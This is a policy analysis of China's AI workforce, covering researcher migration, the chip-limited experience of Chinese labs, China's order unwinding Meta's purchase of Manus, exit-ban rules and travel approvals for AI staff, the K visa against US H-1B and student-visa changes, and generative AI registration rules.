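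Migration data reflect pay and everything else that matters to researchers. Despite the difference in salaries, 68 percent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were in China in 2025. Young researchers who had recently moved back told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours. The pay gap could still draw away a few exceptional people without changing the percentage much.

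### Caution and pressure to ship

Leaders of Chinese AI companies worry more about what their researchers choose to work on than about how many they have. Several of them spoke at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing, in January 2026, and ChinaTalk translated the discussion in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. Once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. Fewer people want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, because nobody knows whether the work will succeed. Yao also thought that Chinese companies, except DeepSeek, care too much about benchmark rankings.

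Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years, and called even that very optimistic. He thought wealthy Americans were more willing than wealthy Chinese people to back risky technology. But he and Tang Jie of Z.ai thought younger Chinese researchers were becoming bolder.

These are informed opinions, and Yao has worked in both countries, but the panel offered no data. Yao himself said American laboratories may differ more from one another than from Chinese ones. He also thought much of the gap might come from OpenAI's earlier start, in which case it should shrink with time.

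Moonshot's work on Kimi K2 shows both the strength and the limitation that Yao described. The company trained the model with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that Keller Jordan and others had introduced in 2024. Yang said that Muon doubled how much the model learned from each token. Muon also made training unstable, so Moonshot developed a fix that let it train a trillion-parameter model. This was difficult and original engineering, but it began with a method that already worked at a smaller scale.

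Pressure to release products varies widely between companies. Lin said meeting delivery requirements used most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research on next-generation models. DeepSeek seems to face much less pressure. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, claims that his staff work no overtime and have no performance targets (Royle, 2026, *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*). Founders have an interest in describing their companies this way, but DeepSeek's narrow range of products makes the claim more believable.

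### What researchers can't learn without chips

Experience with very large training runs is the one kind of expertise that China can't easily produce at home. Some problems appear only at a certain scale, so researchers who haven't trained a model that large haven't had to solve them. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's researchers may be just as talented as OpenAI's, but they had no chance to learn from a run of that size.

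The chip shortage affects students too. Lin explained that Alibaba had built a model with 1.8 billion parameters for its own experiments because it could not run them all on one with 7 billion. In 2023 a junior colleague persuaded him to publish it. Many master's and doctoral students also lacked the computing power to experiment on the larger model, and the small one would help them graduate on time. American universities are short of chips as well, but their students can more easily join companies that have plenty.

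A shortage of chips may also explain some of the caution that Yao attributed to culture. Suppose each new idea has a 10 percent chance of working. A laboratory with enough chips to test ten ideas has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, but a laboratory that can test only one would be sensible to copy something that already works. If this explanation is right, more chips would lead Chinese researchers to take more risks even if their attitudes did not change.

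Working with few chips teaches some useful skills. Lin pointed out that poor teams have to design their models and computing systems together, while rich ones have little reason to. Chinese researchers are very good at this work, and it helps them get more from each chip, but they can't learn from it how a model ten times as large will behave.

### How much a lack of talent slows Chinese AI

Liang seems to regard chips as a much bigger problem than people. Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, cites Liang's July 2024 statement that restrictions on advanced chips, rather than money, were holding DeepSeek back. In July 2026 a transcript of a meeting with investors leaked. According to the summary in Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), Liang thought computing power was the one thing keeping China's best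 laboratories from catching up.

The transcript is not an official record. Sinocism, a newsletter about China, translated a version that a Chinese company had compiled from more than three hours of discussion. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) described the remarks only as "widely attributed" to Liang and reported that DeepSeek suspended its fundraising days later. A founder raising money to buy chips also has a reason to say that he lacks only chips. Still, the evidence on where researchers study and work fits his opinion better than the old idea of a brain drain.

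China's supply of trained researchers therefore probably does very little to slow its AI development, and could become an advantage over the next decade. American developers depend partly on the same supply. As many NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China as from the United States, so if Chinese graduates stopped coming, American companies would have to replace a large part of their future workforce.

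The lack of senior people who have worked on the largest training runs probably causes some delay, but most of that delay comes from the chip shortage and would shrink if the shortage ended. If each large run takes about three months, a Chinese company with enough chips could complete three or four in a year and learn much of what it had missed. It could learn faster by hiring people such as Yao, with experience at American companies, although Chinese limits on researchers' travel may make some of them reluctant to return.

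## Manus and the controls on leaving China

Researchers who return to China may find it hard to leave again. In 2026 the government began requiring some AI staff at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The government also ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. These controls may keep skilled people and promising companies in the country, but they could also slow Chinese AI by discouraging researchers from coming back, pushing founders to leave sooner and making start-ups less attractive to investors.

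### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its founder, Xiao Hong, started a software company in Wuhan around 2015. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces Manus to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company dating from April 2022 whose engineers built the early version. A Singapore company, also called Butterfly Effect, followed around 2023. Chinese start-ups often set up such foreign companies to raise money from investors abroad.

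Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, reportedly at a valuation of about $500 million. Tencent and two Chinese funds, ZhenFund and HSG, also took part. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

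On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Even at the lower figure, Benchmark's stake would have roughly quadrupled in value in eight months.

### The order to undo the sale

On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the sale complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, and cross-border data transfers and mergers. In March *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being.

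Accounts of that restriction differ. Chambers points out that the *Journal* described guidance rather than a formal exit ban, while a Reuters report published by KSL, *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*, refers to travel bans. The ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter. Few executives would test either kind of restriction by trying to leave, but a formal ban normally comes with written reasons and a way to contest it, which informal advice lacks.

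On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) wrote that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 security review measures.

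Those measures are the only confirmed legal basis for the order. They require a foreign investor to notify the government before taking control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including key technologies and important internet services. Officials can approve the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. They can also make the parties reverse a completed deal, and the parties cannot appeal officials' decisions.

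The Ministry of Commerce has not announced any finding under the other rules it listed in January. Some may not have applied. China's catalogue of restricted technologies, for example, has an entry for speech recognition and AI interfaces, but it covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's ethnic minorities.

The legal basis for applying Chinese rules to an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one is less clear. Chambers suggests that officials relied on a law covering investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". The order prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project", without naming a company. O'Melveny, an American law firm, thinks officials chose that word so that the order would cover the underlying Chinese business regardless of the corporate structure. Manus's engineers had developed the product in Beijing,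 and Xiao still owned 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025.

This reconstruction is plausible, but the order included no reasons, so other founders can't tell how much research in China, or how many Chinese staff, would bring their companies under the same rules. In its report on the order, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) said only that China supports international business and technology cooperation that follows the necessary legal procedures.

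### Manus after the separation

Meta cut Manus employees off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders were then looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus told some users to save their work because it had to delete everything they had produced since the sale. Manus became independent again on 1 September, with Xiao and his co-founders Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao still in charge.

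Five weeks later its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Bloomberg had reported a target valuation of about $4 billion. Leida Caijing's *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天”* (2026) called the funding the largest single investment that any Chinese AI application company had disclosed.

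Huxiu's *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人* (2026) reported that Manus was advertising 17 jobs, all in Beijing, and preparing a product for the Chinese market. The most popular jobs drew more than a thousand applications a day. Manus had cut its Chinese workforce a year earlier, and the Chinese government presumably hoped it would hire there again, but 17 jobs is a small number for a company that had just raised $500 million.

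Chambers defends the order as protection for a young industry. Chinese founders can use the country's cheap engineers, electricity and data to build a product, then move abroad and sell it to an American company, which may buy it only to remove a competitor. If many did so, China would keep losing companies just as they became successful. Manus, for example, had reached annual recurring revenue of $400 million to $500 million by the end of June 2026, nearly half of what Z.ai reported that summer.

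But Manus makes an agent that coordinates language models, and it is not one of China's frontier developers, so keeping it does little directly to help China train better models. A Chinese version would presumably bring some business to the companies that do train them. Meta also had about five months with Manus's staff and systems before it cut the connection, and its engineers keep whatever they learned. Meta's Muse, which had more than five million downloads in its first 22 days, now competes with Manus abroad. The order therefore failed to spare Manus an American rival, though this isn't evidence that Meta copied anything.

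### The grounds for an exit ban

Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation on leaving and entering China that took effect on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 contains three grounds for an exit ban, according to the Chinese and English text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

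| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A central government department or the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
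| Violations that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce or another central government department | No limit given |

The third ground, which matters most for AI, applies to a Chinese citizen who "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" if the violation "may endanger national industrial security or technological security".

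Lawyers disagree about how broadly the regulation allows exit bans. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials must identify a violation and cannot ban people from leaving solely because of their job or employer. They add that the regulation creates no general system of travel approval. In *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that specialises in trade controls, reads the regulation as a clear basis for exit bans on national security grounds, even when nobody has broken a specific law such as the export control rules.

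The wording supports Song and Guan, but "or other regulations" gives officials a lot of discretion. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses the rules only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

A ban may also be hard to contest. The authorities must normally explain in writing why they imposed it and how to challenge it, but Article 6 lets them skip this if notice could affect national security. They could easily make that argument in a case about AI technology. An engineer might then learn of the ban only at passport control.

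The regulation could affect many more trips than officials block. Song and Guan warn that people can export controlled technology through a conversation, a laptop or remote access. A researcher who answers questions after a conference talk may not know exactly what they are allowed to say. Employers may therefore refuse legal trips. The Cyberspace Administration of China tried to reassure people that the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

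### Travel approval at private companies

Separate controls cover people who have broken no rules. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Some also had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

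On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now also needed approval to leave China, even for short trips. Internetua's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which summarised the report, said that agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement, according to two of Bloomberg's sources. Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026) added that this was not a complete travel ban, that officials expected to add more names, and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every family.

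| | Published regulation | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Citizens who break certain rules | Selected AI and chip specialists, and some of their relatives |
| Reason | A violation that may endanger security | The importance of the person's work |
| Effect | A ban on leaving China | A need for approval before each trip |
| Start | 15 September 2026 | Early 2026, with families added by September |
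| Evidence | Official text | Unnamed people, mostly quoted by Bloomberg |

The regulation can't be the original basis for these approvals, because they began months before it took effect. Article 4 also doesn't mention relatives. The regulation may still make the approvals easier to enforce, since someone who ignores an informal instruction could now also face a formal ban.

The reports of travel approvals are credible but hard to check. China has long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, and extending them to private AI companies would be a natural step for a government that now considers those companies strategically important. However, most of the news coverage repeated Bloomberg, so it adds little independent confirmation. Bloomberg's sources also did not say how many people are affected or what share of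 requests officials refuse. The system would be mainly an inconvenience if officials approve nearly every trip within days, but close to an exit ban if they refuse half.

### Founders who leave earlier

Manus left China after its engineers had built the product there, which gave Beijing a reason to treat it as Chinese. A founder who wants to avoid this could move before starting the work. Zhou advises founders to consider from the start where they do their research, who owns the results and whether important staff will be able to travel. Song and Guan emphasize the need for legal review when a company relocates its core team or transfers technology abroad in a change of ownership, both of which happened at Manus.

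The government has also made it harder to move a company abroad. A regulation on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026 explicitly covers individuals living in China as well as companies (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》新规速递*). It applies when they use money, assets or other support to gain ownership or control of a business abroad, even indirectly. It also creates a security review for such investments (Lan, Wang and Xie, 2026, *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读*). A founder who transfers a project from Beijing to a new company in Singapore could need permission for the transfer, long before any foreign buyer appears. Much will depend on the detailed rules for individuals, which the government had not yet written when it issued the regulation.

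These rules work best on people who already have something valuable to move. A student who leaves for a doctorate in California and starts a company there has no Chinese business for officials to review, and officials don't yet know the student is worth keeping. Strict controls on successful people could therefore lead ambitious people to leave before they succeed. Bloomberg similarly suggested in its September report that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad.

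So far, the claim that Chinese founders will leave earlier is a prediction by lawyers and journalists, and lawyers have some interest in making the rules sound alarming. Manus has moved back towards Beijing, but it had little choice. Registration records would be a better guide. If the prediction were right, a growing share of Chinese founders' start-ups would have their first office, not just their holding company, in Singapore or the United States.

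### Returning researchers and foreign contacts

Most NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree already work in China, so the controls can keep only the minority who would otherwise leave. That minority could include very valuable people. If a few senior engineers at DeepSeek wanted to join an American company, stopping them would help DeepSeek immediately. Any loss from researchers abroad who decide not to return would come later and be much harder to notice.

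Travel controls could matter even if they discourage only a few researchers from returning to China. One of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved back founded Moonshot. If travel controls had discouraged two of those ten at random, China would have had a one in five chance of losing Moonshot's founder. The researchers China most needs from abroad, those who have worked on the largest training runs, are also the most likely to need travel approval once they return. Some will have homes, relatives or a spouse's career in the United States, and the extension of the controls to families gives them another reason to hesitate.

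It will be hard to tell whether this is happening. Researchers tend to return long after finishing their doctorates, so a change in 2026 may not be visible in the totals until the 2030s. Meanwhile, American visa policy and suspicion of Chinese scientists may push more people to return, which could hide the effect of Beijing's controls. Interviews with researchers who turned down jobs in China would provide earlier evidence, but it would only be anecdotal.

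Chinese companies may also lose more from limits on travel, by missing information, than they gain by protecting secrets. Because American companies publish less than Chinese ones, Chinese researchers have more to gain from informal conversations at conferences. They can still read papers and join video calls, but people are less likely to discuss failed experiments in either. The controls do protect unpublished knowledge, such as how to keep a large training run stable, and they make it harder for American companies to recruit the people who have it.

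Authors can publish at NeurIPS without attending, so conference papers can't show how much contact Chinese researchers have lost. It would be more useful to compare how many authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek presented in person before and after the controls began. The comparison would have to account for waits for foreign visas, which can keep researchers away regardless of Beijing's controls.

Foreign researchers may also become more reluctant to visit China. Chinese law allows the authorities to stop foreigners from leaving for several reasons, including being a suspect in a criminal case. Chong cited the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in June 2026. The case has no known connection to AI, but it may still worry visitors who read about it.

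### What investors can expect from a sale

Zhou thinks investors can no longer count on selling a sensitive technology company to a foreign buyer at a high price. This could greatly reduce their returns. Suppose a fund expects foreign companies to buy one in ten of its start-ups and another one in ten to list on a stock exchange, each at ten times what the fund paid, while the rest fail. The fund expects to double its money. Without the foreign sales it would only break even, unless some of those companies could list or find a Chinese buyer instead.

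Manus did find other investors, and its owners are better off on paper than if the sale had gone through, because its reported valuation is twice the price Meta was said to have paid. But the sale would have given them money for their shares, and the valuation is only an estimate of what those shares might fetch. Benchmark, an American firm, did not share in the later increase because Tencent had already taken over its stake when the founders bought the company back. Manus is reportedly considering a reorganisation that would allow it to list in Hong Kong, which would give its remaining investors another way to sell.

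The valuation fell relative to revenue. Meta reportedly paid about 20 times Manus's annual recurring revenue, while the October investors paid eight to ten times. The loss of foreign buyers might explain some of the drop, but other explanations are simpler. A buyer usually pays extra for full control, and fast-growing companies tend to become cheaper relative to revenue as they get bigger. Competition has also increased, as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are building agents into products that people already use.

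Investors evidently will pay a great deal for a Chinese AI company with no prospect of a foreign sale, at least while the Hong Kong market is strong. Beijing would not let an American firm buy a company like Z.ai, yet at its share price on 1 September Z.ai was worth about $70 billion, or roughly 70 times its annual recurring revenue. The block would do more damage if share prices fell and companies could no longer list, because investors would then have lost both of the usual ways to get their money back.

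Manus's successful funding round is weak evidence of how younger start-ups would fare. Manus was famous and had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue when it sought new investment. A team with only a prototype might have been turned away, and nobody outside the fund would know. A better test would be to compare the terms offered to AI agent companies, which might have hoped for a foreign buyer, with those offered to companies that were only ever likely to interest the Chinese state or Chinese customers.

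Washington has also reduced the number of possible foreign investors by restricting American investment in Chinese AI. The restrictions began in January 2025, more than a year before the Manus order, so Beijing is not solely responsible for any fall in investors' expectations. The United States has also forced the reversal of a cross-border technology purchase. ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok, and in 2020 the US government ordered it to sell the American business. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of it when a new joint venture took over in early 2026.

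The TikTok case took more than five years and went to the Supreme Court, while Beijing ordered the Manus sale undone within four months and gave no reasons. A long dispute is expensive too, but a published judgment gives the next company some idea of what the government will allow. American measures mostly restrict foreign ownership and the movement of money and technology, and they don't generally require engineers at private AI companies to get permission for personal trips abroad.

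Chinese founders who lose a foreign buyer have fewer choices at home than American founders, who can usually find a wealthy domestic buyer. The largest American technology companies have far more to spend than Tencent or Alibaba. Chinese companies can partly replace foreign buyers, and Tencent is now Manus's largest outside institutional shareholder, though it bought only a stake in the company.

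## China's K visa and competition for foreign researchers

China has tried to attract young scientists from other countries while tightening its controls on AI staff who want to leave. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for foreign graduates in science and technology. Few foreigners work in Chinese AI, whereas American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. US policy since 2025 has put part of that advantage at risk.

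### What the K visa offers

The State Council created the K visa in August 2025 by amending its rules on foreigners' entry and exit. According to China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses, the visa is open to people with at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from a recognised university or research institution anywhere in the world. Young professionals who teach or do research at such institutions also qualify. Applicants don't need a Chinese employer or host. Visa holders can study, do research, take part in cultural exchanges and start businesses.

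Liu noted in *China creates new visa for young STEM talent in national tech drive* that the State Council had not defined "young talent". In its announcement, *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025), the government promised more convenient terms than the 12 existing visa types on number of entries, validity and length of stay, but left it to embassies and consulates to publish the specific conditions.

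It was also unclear whether K visa holders could take an ordinary job. China Briefing's list of activities for the visa does not include paid employment, and foreigners in China normally need a work permit. A graduate might therefore be able to look for a job at Moonshot on a K visa but have to change visas before starting work.

China's State Council issued the K visa decree on 7 August 2025, six weeks before President Trump announced a $100,000 fee on some H-1B work visas. Many people nevertheless saw the K visa as China's answer to the fee.

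The visa was unpopular in China. In August 2025, the unemployment rate among Chinese people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 18.9 percent. Users of the social network Weibo asked why the government was inviting foreign graduates when Chinese ones could not find jobs, and some were openly hostile to Indians. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, defended the policy and accused critics of misreading it. There seem to be no public figures on how many K visas China has issued.

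### Why few foreign researchers move to China

China's 2020 census counted 845,697 foreigners on the mainland, about 0.06 percent of the population. In the United States, about 15 percent of residents were born abroad. The Chinese figure leaves out immigrants who have become citizens, but the 2010 census found only 1,448 of them.

Chinese AI companies don't publish figures on foreign staff, but The Economist's data on NeurIPS authors give a rough idea of the foreign share. About 92 percent of the authors working in China in 2025 had earned their first degree there. Some of the other 8 percent are probably Chinese citizens who went abroad for their first degree, so the foreign share is likely below 8 percent.

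Language is an obstacle because most Chinese companies work in Mandarin, while researchers everywhere write papers in English and can use it at work in California. Settling permanently is also difficult. China issued only 7,356 permanent residence cards between 2004 and 2013, while the United States grants permanent residence to about a million people in a typical year. China does not recognise dual nationality, so foreigners who become citizens must give up their old passports.

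Public opinion makes these rules hard to relax. In early 2020 the Ministry of Justice proposed easier terms for permanent residence, and an angry reaction online led it to promise revisions. The K visa offers entry without a promise of settlement, which avoids that argument but also makes the visa less attractive to people choosing where to build a career.

Foreign researchers in China also have to deal with internet controls, which block Google, YouTube and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Employers can arrange approved international connections, and many people get around the blocks in other ways, so the controls probably affect life outside work more than research.

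Language, family ties and the chance to settle probably do more than pay, internet controls or political risk to explain why foreign researchers stay away from China. Pay is lower than at the leading American companies, and foreigners can face exit bans, but most leading Chinese researchers work in China despite similar pay, the same internet controls and at least as much political risk. The K visa doesn't change language, family ties or the chance to settle, so it mainly helps people who already want to go.

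Chinese companies can also hire foreigners to work outside China, as MiniMax has tried to do in San Francisco. This gives the companies some foreign expertise but does little for the laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou.

### What immigrants contribute to American AI

About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degrees in China, about 35 percent in the United States, and about 30 percent elsewhere. If American institutions had employed only people with American first degrees, their share of all NeurIPS authors in 2025 would have been about 11 percent instead of 32.

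Immigrants also start many American AI companies. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours more immigration, found in 2023 that 28 of 43 leading American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder, and 18 had a founder who first came as an international student. The foundation drew the companies from a *Forbes* list of promising private firms, so the count leaves out Google and Meta. At Google, six of the eight researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, were born outside the United States, according to *Wired*.

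Universities are the main route into the United States for foreign researchers. Childs (2026), in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*, reported that 286,168 international students were studying mathematics or computer science. Of the 423,078 international graduate students across all subjects, 27 percent were Chinese. A further 61,545 Chinese graduates were working under Optional Practical Training (OPT), a programme that lets foreign students take jobs in their field after their degrees.

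### The $100,000 H-1B fee

After OPT, many graduates move to an H-1B visa, which an American employer must sponsor. Companies enter a lottery for 85,000 new places a year, while universities are exempt from the limit. Indians receive nearly 70 percent of H-1B approvals and Chinese nationals about 12 percent, according to *H-1B Workers in Tech* (2026).

Trump's September 2025 proclamation required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker who was outside the United States. Ostrovsky quotes business professor Subodha Kumar, who warned that the fee might damage American innovation. But according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), the fee does not apply to people already in the country who change from another visa. An AI company could therefore hire a foreign graduate of Stanford without paying the fee, but would have to pay it for an equally able graduate from Zurich.

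The administration's figures suggest that the policy affected other employers more than AI developers. Large IT outsourcing companies entered 2,055 workers in the lottery for fiscal year 2027, down from 24,946. The government has also weighted the lottery towards higher wages, according to National Law Review's *H-1B Program Update* (2026). Both changes should improve the odds for a well-paid AI researcher. Officials approved more than 700 petitions for which employers paid the fee. They also reported a 97 percent fall in new visa applications at consulates between fiscal years 2025 and 2027, but fiscal year 2027 had not yet begun, so it is unclear what they compared.

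As of late September 2026, the government could not collect the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. Twenty Democratic state attorneys general had sued, and on 8 June a judge ruled that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised. An appeals court in Boston refused to suspend that ruling on 24 July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the decision applies nationwide while the government appeals. A court in Washington had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, according to NPZ Law Group's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again*, so the dispute may go to the Supreme Court. Despite the June ruling, Trump extended the proclamation that imposed the fee to 21 September 2027.

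Two newer proposals would hurt AI companies more because they cover students already in the country. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that falls under the annual limit, including those for people with advanced American degrees. Most petitions from universities would be exempt. The department presents the charge as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system, perhaps because a court had rejected the earlier fee as a tax.

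The department has also proposed that universities pay $70,000 for each student who uses OPT (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities*). With both fees, moving one graduate from a degree through OPT to an H-1B would cost $173,265. OpenAI or Google could easily afford that for a good researcher, but a start-up might not be able to. A university has little reason to pay $70,000 so that a former student can work for someone else. The OPT fee was still a proposal in mid-November.

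### Fewer international students

The Institute of International Education counts foreign students in the United States each year and publishes an early survey of the next autumn's enrolment. Childs reports the full count for 2025/26, and Hollingsworth reports the survey for autumn 2026.

| Change from a year earlier | 2025/26 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All international students | −3% | −9% |
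| New students | −18% | −15% |
| Undergraduates | −0.3% | −3% |
| Graduate students | −13% | −15% |
| Graduates working under OPT | +14% | −6% |

The autumn survey covers only about 800 institutions, but last year's was accurate. Open Doors' *Fall Snapshot Key Findings 2025* (2025) reported declines of 17 percent in new students and 12 percent in graduate students, each within one percentage point of the full count. If the 2026 survey is equally accurate, the United States has about 30 percent fewer new international students and about 26 percent fewer international graduate students than two years earlier.

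These totals probably overstate the loss to AI research so far. In 2025/26 the number of master's students fell by 22 percent, while the number of doctoral students rose by 3 percent. Almost all of the decline in graduate students came from India, which sent roughly 60,000 fewer. The number from China fell by only 5 percent, or about 6,000.

Total doctoral enrollment, however, falls slowly when fewer students start. If a doctorate takes five years and intake had been constant, a 15 percent fall in new students lowers the total by only 3 percent in the first year. Researchers who would have started in 2026 and finished around 2031 will be missing from American laboratories in the 2030s.

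In the autumn survey, 88 percent of institutions blamed visa applications for the decline and 70 percent blamed travel restrictions. University officials don't know every applicant's reasons. The institute also found that the cost of an American degree and competition from other countries contributed. Fanta Aw, who heads an association for international education, told Hollingsworth that students were worried about research funding and that some were going to China instead.

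In summer 2026, the US government completed a rule that would require federal approval for stays of more than four years, but a judge has temporarily blocked it. The rule would affect doctoral students most because of the four-year limit. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) found that it had added to Chinese students' worries.

### Chinese scientists who leave the United States

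Returning Chinese citizens need no visa, and they already have the language and family ties that foreign researchers lack. American policy therefore affects China's supply of returning researchers much more directly than the K visa does. Some returning scientists have taken foreign citizenship, and China Briefing suggests that the K visa could make it easier for them to come back for temporary projects. A large number of K visas would therefore not necessarily mean that China had begun to attract people with no earlier connection to it.

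The best evidence on scientists leaving the United States concerns the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. It was meant to catch economic spies, but prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding, and several of the cases collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) traced scientists' moves using the addresses on their publications. Departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the programme began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese-origin academics in the United States, 61 percent had thought about leaving.

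The pandemic and better jobs in China could explain part of the rise in departures. The starting rate was also low, so most people stayed even after a 75 percent increase. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of leading AI researchers, which covers much of the same period, the great majority stayed.

No comparable study covers the measures taken since 2025. *Trump's H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026) describes a technology worker who moved back to India after 15 years, partly because H-1B holders who lose their jobs have only 60 days to find another. Such cases help explain why people leave, but they can't be used to estimate the number leaving.

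The United States can also lose researchers without China gaining them. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Packer and Huang that Trump was "in a way, a godsend" for Chinese technology, but Huang wrote in the same article that many skilled Chinese AI researchers were moving to Europe and Singapore, where they expected more openness and better funding. Indian engineers who can't get an H-1B are even less likely than Chinese researchers to choose Beijing.

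### Whether China needs foreign researchers

In numbers alone, China can manage without foreign researchers. Of every 100 NeurIPS authors in 2025, about 50 had a first degree from China. Of those, 34 worked in China, 11 in the United States and five elsewhere. Only about three of the other 50 worked in China. If a quarter of the 16 Chinese graduates abroad returned, China would gain four researchers, more than it now draws from the rest of the world.

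Returnees are less able to replace foreign researchers when a company needs a particular kind of experience. Few of the GPT-5 contributors whom The Economist traced had a Chinese degree. Where someone studied is only a rough guide to whether they might move to China, but the finding suggests that Chinese companies would struggle to recruit most of the people who worked on OpenAI's largest models, even if they could match American pay. American companies can try to hire any of these people, and DeepSeek's staff too if Beijing lets them leave.

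A single unusual immigrant can also matter a great deal. Andrew Yao, a Shanghai-born winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and later gave up his American citizenship. The undergraduate class he set up at Tsinghua has trained many of China's leading computer scientists. China has had much less success attracting foreign-born people of his standing.

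Immigration therefore probably explains little of China's present lag. The lack of it does make catching up harder, because China can't easily hire foreigners with the experience that its own researchers have had too few chips to gain. American restrictions could shrink the US advantage in the 2030s, but only if they continued for years and affected doctoral students, whose numbers had not fallen by 2025/26. American companies can also employ people abroad whom the US government turns away. Google DeepMind, for example, is headquartered in London, and OpenAI has an office in Zurich.

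## Registration and censorship of generative AI services

A Chinese company needs official approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) checks whether the model avoids prohibited content, much of it political. The process can take months, and the rules cover training data as well as chatbot output. These requirements could slow Chinese AI development by delaying products, using up staff time or making the models worse.

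### Which services need approval

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that offer their models to other businesses through an API. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

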